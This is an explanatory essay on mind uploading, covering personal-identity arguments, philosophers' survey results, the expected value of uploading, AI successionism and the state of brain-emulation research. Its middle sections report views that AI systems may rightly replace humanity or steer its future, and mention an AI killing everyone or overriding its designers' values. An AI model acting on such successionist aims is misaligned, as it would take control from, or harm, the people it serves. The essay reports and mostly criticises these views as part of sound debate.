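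Even then, a second claimant could appear. In the ancient puzzle of the ship of Theseus, sailors replace a ship's planks one by one, and most people say that it remains the same ship. Thomas Hobbes added someone who collects the old planks and builds a second ship from them. Suppose a second team of surgeons keeps Ruth's living tissue, reassembles it and wakes it up. A biological woman and an artificial one would again both claim to be Ruth, and many people would now be less sure that the artificial one was right. But the second team has done nothing to the artificial woman, so anyone who changes their mind on hearing about that team is relying on something like the closest-continuer account.

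Chalmers then speeds the procedure up. If Ruth survives replacement over 100 months, she should also survive it over several hours while awake. Replacing a few neurons at a time wouldn't interrupt her consciousness, so it would be continuous from start to finish, which he considers extremely strong evidence that the same person survives. He sees no difference in principle between hours and minutes, or minutes and seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading, and it is hard to say why she would die in this version if she survives the slow one.

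This argument and the duplication argument have opposite conclusions, so at least one has a false premise. Chalmers suggests that a pessimist should deny that the instant version is like the others, because the half-replaced brains may be needed to carry identity from the old system to the new one. His own instincts favour survival, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is "reasonably confident" that people could survive gradual replacement, and sure that it is the safest kind of uploading. The second judgment is easier to accept, because on nearly every account gradual replacement is at least as likely to preserve Ruth as a scan that slices up her brain, but it doesn't show that her chance of survival is high.

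### How philosophers vote

In October 2020, about a thousand philosophers answered a survey question on whether someone would survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that 27.5 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards death, and 18.4 per cent gave some other answer.

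The survey doesn't show how many respondents chose death because they think the upload would be someone else and how many because they think it would feel nothing. Its question about teleportation provides some evidence, since a teleporter would build a normal biological body from new matter. On that question, 35.2 per cent chose survival and 40.1 per cent chose death. If similar groups answered both questions, the difference in results suggests that some philosophers think a person could survive being copied into a new body but not into a computer.

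The answers also depend heavily on which account of identity people hold. In a 2009 survey, Chalmers found that supporters of a psychological account favoured the view that a person survives teleportation, by 67 per cent to 22, while supporters of a biological account favoured the view that the person dies, by 70 per cent to 12. When Pigliucci (2012) asked readers of a philosophy blog what happens to Captain Kirk if the transporter in *Star Trek* produces two of him, the most popular of 41 answers was that Kirk dies.

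The split among philosophers suggests that someone who is 95 per cent sure of surviving a scan is overconfident, unless she has an argument that most specialists have missed. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim, however, that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth.

### Agar's bet

Agar, whose case for staying human relied on values, also has a purely self-interested argument against uploading. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), he treats the decision as a bet, which is lost if the upload isn't conscious, and argues that even someone who expects to survive should refuse it. The argument works equally well if the upload is conscious but is somebody else, because the original person is dead either way.

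Let *p* be the chance that Ruth survives, *U* the value to her of life as an upload, and *B* the value of the life she would have if she kept her body. If death counts as zero, a destructive scan pays only if:

p × U > B

Since the upload must be both conscious and Ruth, *p* is the chance that it is conscious multiplied by the chance that a conscious upload would be her. If these were, for illustration, 80 per cent and 60 per cent, *p* would be 48 per cent. A thousand years as an upload would then be worth 480 years to her, far more than fifty more years of ordinary life.

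Agar replies that fifty years is too low an estimate of how long Ruth would live without uploading. He expects that before anyone can upload, medicine will reach what the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey calls longevity escape velocity, the point at which new treatments add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. If Ruth could live for another 900 years in her own body, she would need a *p* above 90 per cent. She should therefore refuse at 48 per cent, and also at 80 per cent, the level of confidence Agar uses in his own example, since 80 per cent of a thousand years is 800, less than the 900 she could have in her own body.

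An upload's years might also be better than biological ones, with far greater intelligence and no disease. Agar replies that people don't value very large rewards in proportion to their size. Most would take a one-in-ten chance of $1 million over a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both have an expected value of $100,000. He thinks a healthy, moderately enhanced person would already have most of what she wants, and that vast enhancement might even make her stop wanting those things. For example, he suspects that parents find the thought of no longer caring about their children as chilling as the thought of being unable to protect them.

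Agar says that a 20 per cent chance of failure, or less, is enough to make uploading irrational. By the inequality, a 20 per cent chance is enough only if *U* is less than 1.25 times *B*, and a 1 per cent chance only if *U* is less than about 1.01 times *B*. The lottery example makes it plausible that *U* is much less than a thousand times *B*, but not that the two are nearly equal. Agar also assumes life extension will come first, partly because he thinks uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain. This reason is weaker than he supposes if Sandberg and Bostrom are right that researchers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks.

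Agar accepts that the bet looks very different to someone who is dying. If Ruth has two months left, *B* is about a sixth of a year, and a thousand years as an upload would justify the scan at any *p* above roughly 0.02 per cent. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth presses this point in *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, where he imagines people a century from now asking why their grandparents refused to have their brains preserved and uploaded. He says they will conclude that "bad philosophy" killed their grandparents, not heart disease or cancer. He may be right that refusing is a bad bet for the dying, but calling the philosophy bad doesn't raise *p*, and *U* has to include the chance that the upload's life goes badly.

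A dying person may also have a better option than an immediate scan. If technicians could preserve her brain well enough to revive it later, Chalmers thinks revival would be like waking from a long coma, and she could then choose gradual replacement. Nobody knows whether current preservation methods keep enough information for this.

If the scan is non-destructive, Ruth survives whatever happens to the upload. If she is her living brain, she gains a copy of herself but doesn't live any longer. On Parfit's view, she keeps her own life and gains something as good as a second one. Agar still advises against non-destructive uploading because he doubts that ordinary people could live safely alongside uploads whose powers kept growing.

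### If the person does not survive

If the pessimists are right, uploading everyone by destructive scan would kill eight billion people and replace them with new people who have their memories, friends and plans. Nobody would hold funerals, because every copy would believe that she was the original. Only the copies would get the longer life promised in premise 3 of the evolutionary argument.

Some transhumanists accept that destructive uploading would not preserve the person. According to The New Atlantis, the transhumanist philosopher Patrick Hopkins argues that uploading won't preserve anyone's identity, and that people who hope it will are treating the mind as something separate from the body that can be moved. In IEET's *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same*, the transhumanist Gennady Stolyarov writes that uploading a mind and then killing the body is about the most counterproductive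 thing a person who wants to go on living could do. Both can consistently support repairing the body or adding artificial parts to it.

An advocate would then have to defend universal uploading as progress without promising anyone survival. The advocate could appeal to an impersonal standard, but that gives no special reason to upload anyone. Another option is to appeal to what people want for others. A dying mother might be glad to leave behind someone who loved her daughter exactly as she did and could finish her work, and Goldwater allows that a copy might be worth making for other people's sake. This is a good reason for a dying mother to be scanned, but it gives a healthy mother no reason to undergo a destructive scan, since her daughter already has her.

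Parfit's view is a better basis for optimism, because it implies that being replaced by a copy is about as good as surviving. But the psychological links he cares about can weaken. An unbroken chain of memories might connect Ruth to an upload 900 years later who remembers nothing of her life and shares none of her aims. If those links are what matter, Ruth has less reason to care about that upload than about the one who wakes up tomorrow, so a thousand years are worth much less to her than in the calculation above. The same is true of 900 years in a biological body, though the links would probably weaken much sooner among uploads who merged as Moravec expects.

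## How uploading differs from replacement by AI

Even if scanning killed a person, the upload would remember that person's childhood and love their children, unlike an AI system built by strangers. AI successionism is the view that AI systems should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. Its supporters can accept an outcome in which no living person continues in any form, but most advocates of uploading can't, because they promise existing people a future.

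*Alignment and succession*, a critical essay from the blog No Set Gauge, credits Andrew Critch with the name "successionism" and separates two versions of the view. Control successionism is the view that AI systems, not people, should steer the future. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe in which only AI systems experienced anything could be good, and perhaps better than ours. Uploading everyone would not rule out AI control. If eight billion uploads let an AI system make all their important decisions, the uploads would still have experiences but would no longer be in charge.

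### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

The best-known quarrel over the idea took place at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. Larry Page accused Musk of being a speciesist, someone who prefers humans to future digital life just as a racist prefers his own race, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. The physicist Max Tegmark describes the quarrel in *Life 3.0* (2017), and the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Business Insider's account of it in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

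Page's side of the argument is known mostly through other people's accounts. Torres reports that Page said the outcome is "almost certain to be good" if people let digital minds be free, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and "the best would win". If Page did say this, his reasoning has the same flaw as premise 5 of the evolutionary argument, because the winner of a competition for resources only has to be good at competing.

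Alexander tests the charge of speciesism by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and they are more advanced than we are. He bets that even Page would want to stop them. Nobody calls Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and Alexander thinks the right to life explains both cases. The charge also doesn't apply to someone who would protect Ruth's upload but not an unrelated AI system. The upload has no human body or genes, so that person can't be favouring a biological species.

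Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, prefers to compare AI systems to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. But parents who would never switch off their child may still defend themselves against that child. Asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, Sutton began by saying that he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA", though people can agree with that and still object to being killed. His remarks come from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

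### Faggella's meetings and effective accelerationism

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Vox reports that he calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and that its followers want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. Its supporters include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up funder Y Combinator, who put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company.

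E/acc gives its followers no more reason to build uploads than to build any other minds of equal ability. Verdon says the movement has no particular allegiance to biology, which could be mistaken for support for uploading. But its website, in a passage that Alexander quotes, also disclaims any affinity for biological humans "or even the human mind structure", which is what an upload preserves.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings called "Worthy Successor". About 100 people attended the one in San Francisco in June 2025, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025). An extract from Wired's report, on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, links the name to Faggella's view that advanced AI should aim at an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the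 future of life. He told the reporter that the event was not about AI that serves forever as humanity's tool.

Sigal Samuel, reporting for Vox, attended a second meeting, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The organisers let her in on condition that she named only the keynote speakers. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it now, and asked whether AI might carry it further.

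Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed. Some were transhumanists who hoped to preserve a version of humanity, eventually by uploading. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on.

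The researcher's consolation is poor, because a library also preserves human text and nobody thinks that makes up for the death of its readers. The biologist's plan is closer to uploading, but for everyone outside the select group it is no better than replacement by AI.

An invitation-only event can't show how common these opinions are. *Alignment and succession* calls successionists few but increasingly influential. A reader who commented on the essay thinks it is unfair to Faggella, who in the reader's view questions whether humans must stay in charge without assuming that AI systems will replace them. The episode list of Faggella's podcast, *The Trajectory*, gives this view some support. On the podcast, Joe Carlsmith, who writes about alignment, named "a wiser, AI-powered civilization" as his successor, and such a civilisation could still include people.

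### Four possible successors

Four kinds of mind might succeed humans. Two begin as scans of human brains. One is a faithful upload, and the other is an upload that has changed its own memory, abilities and wants many times over centuries. The other two are AIs. One is trained on human writing and resembles today's chatbots. The other has no human source and learns by trial and error alone, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself.

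| | Faithful upload | Upload edited over centuries | AI trained on human writing | AI with no human source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity with living people | One person's memories and character, though she may not survive | An unbroken chain back to one person, with perhaps little left of her | None with any particular person | None |
| Inherited values | The person's own, including her faults | Whatever the edits have left | Some, which it learned from text and which further training altered | Only those its designers build in |
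| Likelihood of consciousness | High for functionalists, low for biological naturalists | Similar at first, but an edit could remove what consciousness depends on | Less certain even for functionalists, since it learned to talk like people without copying their brains | Unknown, and its behaviour may give few clues |
| Consent | She can agree to the scan | Each version can agree to the next change, but the first can't foresee the last | Nobody can agree to replacement on everyone's behalf | Nobody can agree to replacement on everyone's behalf |
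| Those who stay biological | Depends on the uploads' numbers, speed and intentions | The same, with a wider gap in ability | Depends on whether people can control or trust it | Depends almost entirely on its aims |

A faithful upload has the strongest claim to be one of us on the first two measures, and a functionalist would add the third. Uploads may do no better than AI on the last measure, because an AI system with no human source might leave people alone if its designers had somehow given it that aim, while a million uploads who wanted more land might not. Ruth's consent doesn't help here, because she can agree only to what happens to her. If uploads later crowded out everyone who had stayed biological, those people would have had no more say than if an AI system had done it.

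### How sharp the line is

The main reason to distinguish sharply between uploading and replacement by AI is that uploading might let existing people survive. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Alexandre Erler distinguishes "benign" extinction, in which humanity disappears but its individual members survive as members of a posthuman species, from "malignant" extinction, in which the individuals disappear as well. If everyone uploaded and survived, the human species might end without anyone dying, whereas replacement by unrelated AI systems offers no one this kind of survival.

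Uploads would also keep human motives without anyone having to write them down. *Alignment and succession* shows why writing them down is difficult, using the example of a man walking in a forest. A stranger offers him plastic plants and drones that will provide more greenery and birdsong than the real forest. The man lists other things he likes, such as the smell and the rustling leaves, and the stranger promises more of those too. The man is right to hesitate, because his list may leave out something that matters to him. Designers of an artificial successor would have to rely on such a list, or on a machine's guess at one. A scan would copy Ruth's love of her daughter along with everything else, even if nobody could say what that love consisted of.

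One commenter on the essay objects that a better forest needn't be plastic. It could have enormous living trees to climb, more animals and no mosquitoes, and people might not regret losing some poor woodland to it. The objection is reasonable, so the parable can't show that every artificial successor would be worse than us. It does show why a scan is a safer way to keep human values than a description of them, at least as long as nobody edits the scan.

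Émile Torres argues that the difference between uploading and replacement by AI matters little. Torres uses "digital eugenics" to mean the wish to do away with biology altogether, either by turning people into digital beings or by building autonomous AI systems to replace our species. The two approaches are compatible. Unlike twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted some human groups to dominate others, the people Torres describes want a new kind of being to take over from humans entirely.

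Torres thinks nobody would survive uploading, which is partly why they can treat the two forms alike. But the beings that replaced us would still differ. Billions of uploads who remembered their families and cared about them would be strangers only in the strict philosophical sense, while an AI system might care about nothing humans recognise. Torres's second reason is that uploads could share memories and character traits until they merged into one "hive mind", as Moravec hoped, though they could also decline to share.

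The word "eugenics" adds more emotion than argument. Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, complains that it makes people sound reprehensible before anyone has examined their views. The complaint is fair when the word is applied to someone who wants to upload only herself. It is less fair to Torres when the word is applied to the biologist on the balcony, who had a select group in mind for the next stage of evolution.

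The strongest case against a sharp line between uploading and replacement by AI is that uploads could edit themselves. Suppose Ruth's upload changes herself once a year, each time replacing 1 per cent of what is left of the original Ruth. After 69 years half of her is left, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. After 500 years less than 1 per cent is left, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007. If an engineer then built an AI system exactly like her, the two would have the same goals and treat biological humans in the same way, although only the upload began as a human. Anyone who welcomed the upload and feared the AI system would be relying entirely on their different histories.

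A faithful upload is still different from an AI system, even if no single edit would turn one into the other. A boy and an old man are very different, though no particular birthday separates youth from old age. Uploads could be edited, so a promise to upload people is not a promise to keep them as they are. How quickly they changed would depend partly on competition.

Merging with AI, which Altman recommends, would also make the distinction between uploading and replacement less clear, but Alexander doubts that mergers would last. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that human-AI mergers will likewise become worse than AI alone. If he is right, an upload who wanted to keep up with AI might have to replace most of what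 made her human.

### Philosophers who defend artificial successors

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction. He claims that if we can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it. He thinks we may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and mental traits we choose. Since they could have better lives than humans, he concludes that we should leave the planet's resources to them.

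Human extinction would do us considerable harm even if it came about gently, because people stopped having children. Billions would miss out on families they wanted, and the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to talk to. Shiller's opening claim is also more convincing when the future generations are going to exist anyway. Many philosophers think that failing to create a happy being wrongs nobody, because nobody misses out. On that view, humans who keep the planet take nothing from creatures who were never made. Readers who want as much happiness as possible, no matter whose, will disagree, and Shiller is most likely to persuade them.

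Like other impersonal standards, his gives no special reason to upload anybody. It even counts against uploading, because Ruth's upload would still have her bad temper and fear of flying, and the electricity it used could run a happier creature instead.

Danaher makes a much milder case in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that building beings with both human and non-human qualities could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. Human children would also provide this, and people could have both.

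Lavazza and Vilaça propose artificial successors only as a fallback, for a scenario in which the Earth is about to become completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life. They suggest leaving behind silicon beings with human-like thought and behaviour. Engineers would train an AI system to have the better dispositions typical of human beings, rather than upload human minds, which Lavazza and Vilaça consider too difficult. Even if the successors felt nothing, they could serve as witnesses to what humans had done, and might one day find a way to make machines conscious or to repeat the natural processes that led to conscious life.

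As evidence that machines can take on human dispositions, Lavazza and Vilaça cite a 2024 experiment by Mei and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-4 took a standard personality questionnaire and tests of trust, fairness, risk aversion and cooperation. Its results closely resembled those of randomly sampled people from many countries. But giving typically human answers in a test is weak evidence that a machine would keep human values for centuries on a planet with no humans, and Lavazza and Vilaça themselves say that the successors' conduct would be unpredictable. They also admit that people would disagree about which traits to pass on, and hope that machine learning could make the choice less controversial. That seems optimistic, since engineers would first have to choose the training examples, and they would disagree about those too.

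Erler worries that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly, when the same effort could go into preventing it. He grants that ignoring the worst case altogether might be irresponsible. But he argues that if the threat is a hostile superintelligent AI, successors able to stop it from interfering with them could presumably also stop it from killing us, so there would be no extinction to prepare for.

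He also asks what a world of unconscious successors would be worth. If psychological continuity is enough for survival and doesn't require experience, they might be us, surviving as what he calls "AI zombies". Erler doesn't find those assumptions persuasive, and he doubts that such a life would be worth having anyway, since few people would want extra decades as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything they did, even if they became superb pianists. He thinks the proposal is much stronger if the successors are conscious.

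### Preferring one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees with successionists that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She still objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she sees no reason to treat humanity differently.

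*Why I am not a successionist* also uses an example to distinguish descent from replacement. Chimpanzee-like animals gradually evolved into humans, and Panickssery finds such a change acceptable if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. In the contrasting case, chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas might be just as admirable as the humans, but the chimps would have every reason to object.

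She is therefore cautious about uploading. She thinks "perhaps this would be fine" if the software had no bugs and she and her family lived lives in it as real as their present ones, even if they evolved at enormous speed. Every intermediate person would have to live a full life, because she values her children for themselves, not for the grandchildren they might produce. She is less sure about editing herself gene by gene into a remote descendant, but leans towards accepting it if she could reflect on each step. In practice, she thinks the risk of mistakes is too high to seek a faster substitute for ordinary biology.

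A commenter on the essay replies that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt their opponents, and rightly resist it. So a preference isn't justified just because it comes from biology. Panickssery can answer this objection by adding that people, on reflection, endorse caring most about their own family. Agar's defence of human values needs the same addition.

*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for slowing AI down is speciesist. It says that supporters often present their case as impartial concern for everyone's welfare, but that the case depends on putting the human species first, even where future AI systems would have better lives. This objection is a problem for anyone who claims to be impartial, but it doesn't weaken Panickssery's argument, because she doesn't claim to be.

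### Two kinds of critic

Some critics oppose both uploading and AI successors. Torres, who speaks for what they call "Team Human", calls for boycotts, protests and regulation of AI companies, but accepts pacemakers and cochlear implants because these improve human life without replacing it. Since the objection is to replacing human life, a better scanning method or proof that an AI system shared our values would not answer it.

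Other critics could accept successors under the right conditions. Alexander would want them to be conscious, to exist as separate individuals, and to have some interest in art, science and philosophy. He would be most willing to accept them if they didn't take over by force. He expects none of this to happen by default, so he wants people to work on it first. An upload would probably meet most of these conditions more easily than an AI would, although an upload of a violent person might try to take over by force.

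Torres treats the two kinds of critic as one group, arguing that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley, from those who fear AI to those who want to speed it up, agrees that the future will be digital. One of Torres's main examples is the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Torres quotes him describing a "happy future" of people transformed into digital beings, and reports that he would sacrifice "all of humanity" to create superintelligent AI systems if that were the only reliable way to do it. That would be a shocking trade, but even as Torres reports it, Yudkowsky's statement is conditional, and he doesn't claim there that the condition holds. In March 2023 he wrote an article for *Time* calling for AI development to be shut down. He may share a distant hope with successionists, but his view of what to do now is much closer to Torres's.

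Another of Torres's papers, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), helps to explain why people who agree about a digital future can still disagree about much else. It sorts opinions about human extinction into three groups. Equivalence views judge extinction only by how it comes about, further-loss views also count the value that the future would have contained, and pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Suppose everyone chose to upload and survived. There would be little to condemn on an equivalence view, while on a further-loss view the judgment would depend on whether the uploads' lives were as good as ours. On either view, it would be wrong for an AI system to kill everyone against their will and then do nothing worthwhile.

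The writer Adam Kirsch makes an even broader comparison than Torres. In a book that Meilaender, Haught and colleagues debated in *Commonweal*, he argues that transhumanists and radical environmentalists both welcome the end of humanity's reign. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls this a "false symmetry". An environmentalist who wants people to disappear so that nature can recover would not want them to return as billions of uploads that need electricity.

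Panickssery suspects that many AI-safety researchers would also be happy to see a good enough AI system replace humanity. A commenter answers that an AI system with the right values would improve a world that already has humans in it, and would replace them only if that were the right thing to do. Panickssery replies that her wish for descendants may have nothing to do with the "right thing", so such a system might still override it. Even a well-designed AI system could therefore threaten people whose values its designers didn't share.

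Both kinds of critic could support the same pause in AI development for now, but they would disagree about when to end it. Critics who accept uploading in principle would want to know whether it was safe and whether people were free to refuse it. Those who reject every digital future would never have a reason to resume development.

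## How far brain emulation has come, and whether the research adds to AI risk

Someone can look forward to uploading and still want the research to stop, because scientists who learn to copy part of a brain may give AI developers something dangerous long before anyone can upload a person. How much to worry about this depends partly on how much work is left and what kind.

### From worms to people

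The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its connectome for nearly forty years, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of it. According to an April 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced attempt is BAAIWorm, a program that reproduces the worm's basic movements. It can't learn, and it doesn't copy any particular worm.

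The tools have still improved enormously since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), even though by its estimate fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Electrodes that used to record a few hundred neurons at a time now record several thousand. Reconstructing each neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome but about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, because faster microscopes and AI have replaced much of the human labour.

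| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Wiring map | Recordings and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete | Models reproduce some behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Several whole brains imaged, with corrections under way | Recordings of calcium activity cover nearly the whole brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Several complete maps of adult brains | Whole-brain models reproduce the known activity of some circuits |
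| Mouse | 70 million | Incomplete | Recordings cover about a million neurons in the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex | Very simplified simulations approach full size |

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human brain has over 1,000 times as many as a mouse's. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. The price per neuron would have to fall a long way before anyone could afford the map, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish.

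Imaging might not be the most expensive part of emulating a brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that twenty electron microscopes need about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, and scanning one with today's machines would cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy could cut this to perhaps $4 billion. It uses a gel to swell the tissue to 16 to 24 times its original width so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. But nobody has yet combined the fastest optics with the best way of preparing the tissue.

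Software then has to trace each neuron through the images, and people have to correct its mistakes. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people, so automation will have to do nearly all of this.

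One promising method gives each neuron its own molecular "barcode", so that software can recognise separate fragments as parts of the same cell. In a 2023 dialogue, *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Sandberg and other participants discussed barcoding as a possible obstacle to a proposed crash programme. The organiser thought the proposal was "huge if true" and too little known.

### What the map leaves out

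A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not everything that happens when they signal. Suppose a neuron's firing rate equals the rate of the neuron before it, multiplied by the strength of the connection and by the later neuron's excitability. If the earlier neuron fires 10 times a second and the later one 60 times, the strength and excitability must multiply to 6. They could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, and recordings of these two cells would fit both answers no matter how long researchers watched. The difference would matter as soon as the later neuron received a signal from somewhere else. Researchers could measure the later neuron's excitability by stimulating it directly, which would bypass the connection.

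This problem is enormous in real brains, and the recordings are incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while also capturing individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal. Calcium imaging makes active neurons light up and can cover nearly all of a zebrafish larva's brain, but calcium rises and falls too slowly to show every spike. Researchers also rarely have both a wiring map and good recordings from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to map ever larger brains completely while still recording from only a small share of their cells.

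Learning is even harder to model. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds within a fraction of a second, but its connections also strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear over hours and weeks. Imaging these connections in full detail destroys the tissue, so researchers can do it only once. Most models leave these changes out. An emulation without them might behave plausibly for a few seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a new memory.

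Giving an upload slightly wrong learning rules might be worse than giving it none. Sleep loss, antidepressants and small genetic differences all affect how people learn and feel, whereas patients who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The memo suggests that an upload with slightly wrong rules might be recognisable at first but change as though it had been taking a drug for years. That is a guess, but if it is right, a short conversation would be a poor test of a new upload.

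In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have "uploaded" a fruit fly, and neuroscientists objected. Whether such a model is an emulation depends on why the simulated fly behaves as it does. It might walk towards sugar because its model neurons work as a fly's neurons do, or because the model brain switches on a walking routine that programmers built into the simulated body. The two would look the same in a video, but only the first would be an emulation.

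Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a model that meets their minimum standard for an emulation may still be inaccurate. One useful test is to silence the same neurons in the model and in living flies and see whether behaviour changes in the same way. A model that passed might still represent a typical fly rather than a particular one. To upload a particular fly, researchers would also have to show that the model retained something that fly had learned.

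### AI will probably come first

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought human brain emulation would be possible before mid-century if existing trends continued and the field got enough funding. Some specialists still give dates in that range, but with large margins of error. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* calls human-scale emulation within our lifetimes "a monumental task". The memo quotes Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, as estimating that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. His estimate assumes success with a much smaller brain, and he says the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

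The memo's author thinks even this would be a generic brain that couldn't learn. The author also expects artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, probably within five to ten years of 2026. Forecasts of general AI vary widely, but uploading would come first only if general AI arrived very late or emulation surprisingly early.

AI also receives far more investment than brain emulation. The memo puts the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 at the equivalent of 40 million Nvidia H100 processors, while brain emulation probably receives a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Spending on the scale of AI could make emulation arrive sooner, but people would have to choose to fund a technology with no obvious early product.

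Advanced AI could also speed up brain research, so brain emulation might follow soon after it. The AI could trace the neurons and design the experiments, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue. Laboratory neurons take one to three months to mature, and a careful team would want to emulate at least one mouse before destroying a human brain. The memo describes a gap of six months as very optimistic and more than a year as more likely.

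Uploading can help people make the main decisions about AI only if it arrives before those decisions are made. If uploads came first, they might work on alignment before anyone built a superhuman AI. If superhuman AI came first and went badly, there might be nobody left to upload. If it went well, people could take their time over uploading and ask the AI for help.

Even if uploads came before AI, they would not remove the danger from it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that uploads would probably go on to build artificial minds, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. He also worried that emulation research would lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain without copying a whole person. He thought such AI might be less safe than either a faithful emulation or an AI designed from scratch.

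In a 2013 paper on the risks of brain emulation, Peter Eckersley and Sandberg argued that the technology would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also suggested, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscience fully understood them. Computers have become much faster since then, so part of the advantage they saw is gone.

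### How research on uploads could help build AI

The main objection to the research develops Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI. Some people concerned about AI risk accept that a complete human emulation would probably help humanity. An uploaded person who cared about others could study the problem at high speed, might carefully increase her own intelligence, and might then stop anyone from building an AI that would kill everybody. She could also become dangerous herself, but they think this risk would be worth taking because they expect AI to be so dangerous.

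Scientists will produce partial brain emulations before any complete one. A partial emulation is a model that reproduces some of the brain's abilities but not a whole person, or the knowledge needed to build such a model. A program that captured how a small patch of cortex learns from a few examples would count, even if it couldn't talk and didn't resemble a human being.

An AI company could take that program, make a thousand copies of the patch, connect them and train the result to earn money. If the brain's way of learning was better than the company's existing methods, the company would have a more capable AI, but nothing in the patch would give it human feelings such as parental love or guilt about lying. Emulation research brings its benefit only when the emulation is complete, but it can cause harm as soon as researchers discover something useful. On this view, the worst kind of project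 could be one that works out how almost all of the brain works and then runs out of money.

Supporters of the research would struggle to keep their partial results secret, because emulation would take years of work by large teams in many fields. Staff would change jobs, and even the news that a method worked would help others find it. A smaller, more secretive project would leak less but also be less likely to succeed.

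Researchers could also try to copy the brain without learning how it works, as Sandberg and Bostrom hoped. That might limit what AI companies learned about intelligence in general, but a machine that can copy a whole brain can also copy part of one, and a company might use that part without understanding it. Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who studies the brain, doubts that copying without understanding would be practical anyway. He says that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it simulates every transistor. Programmers avoid this problem by working out what the circuits do and writing a simpler program that does the same. If brains are similar, emulating them will require understanding how they work, which is the knowledge AI developers most want.

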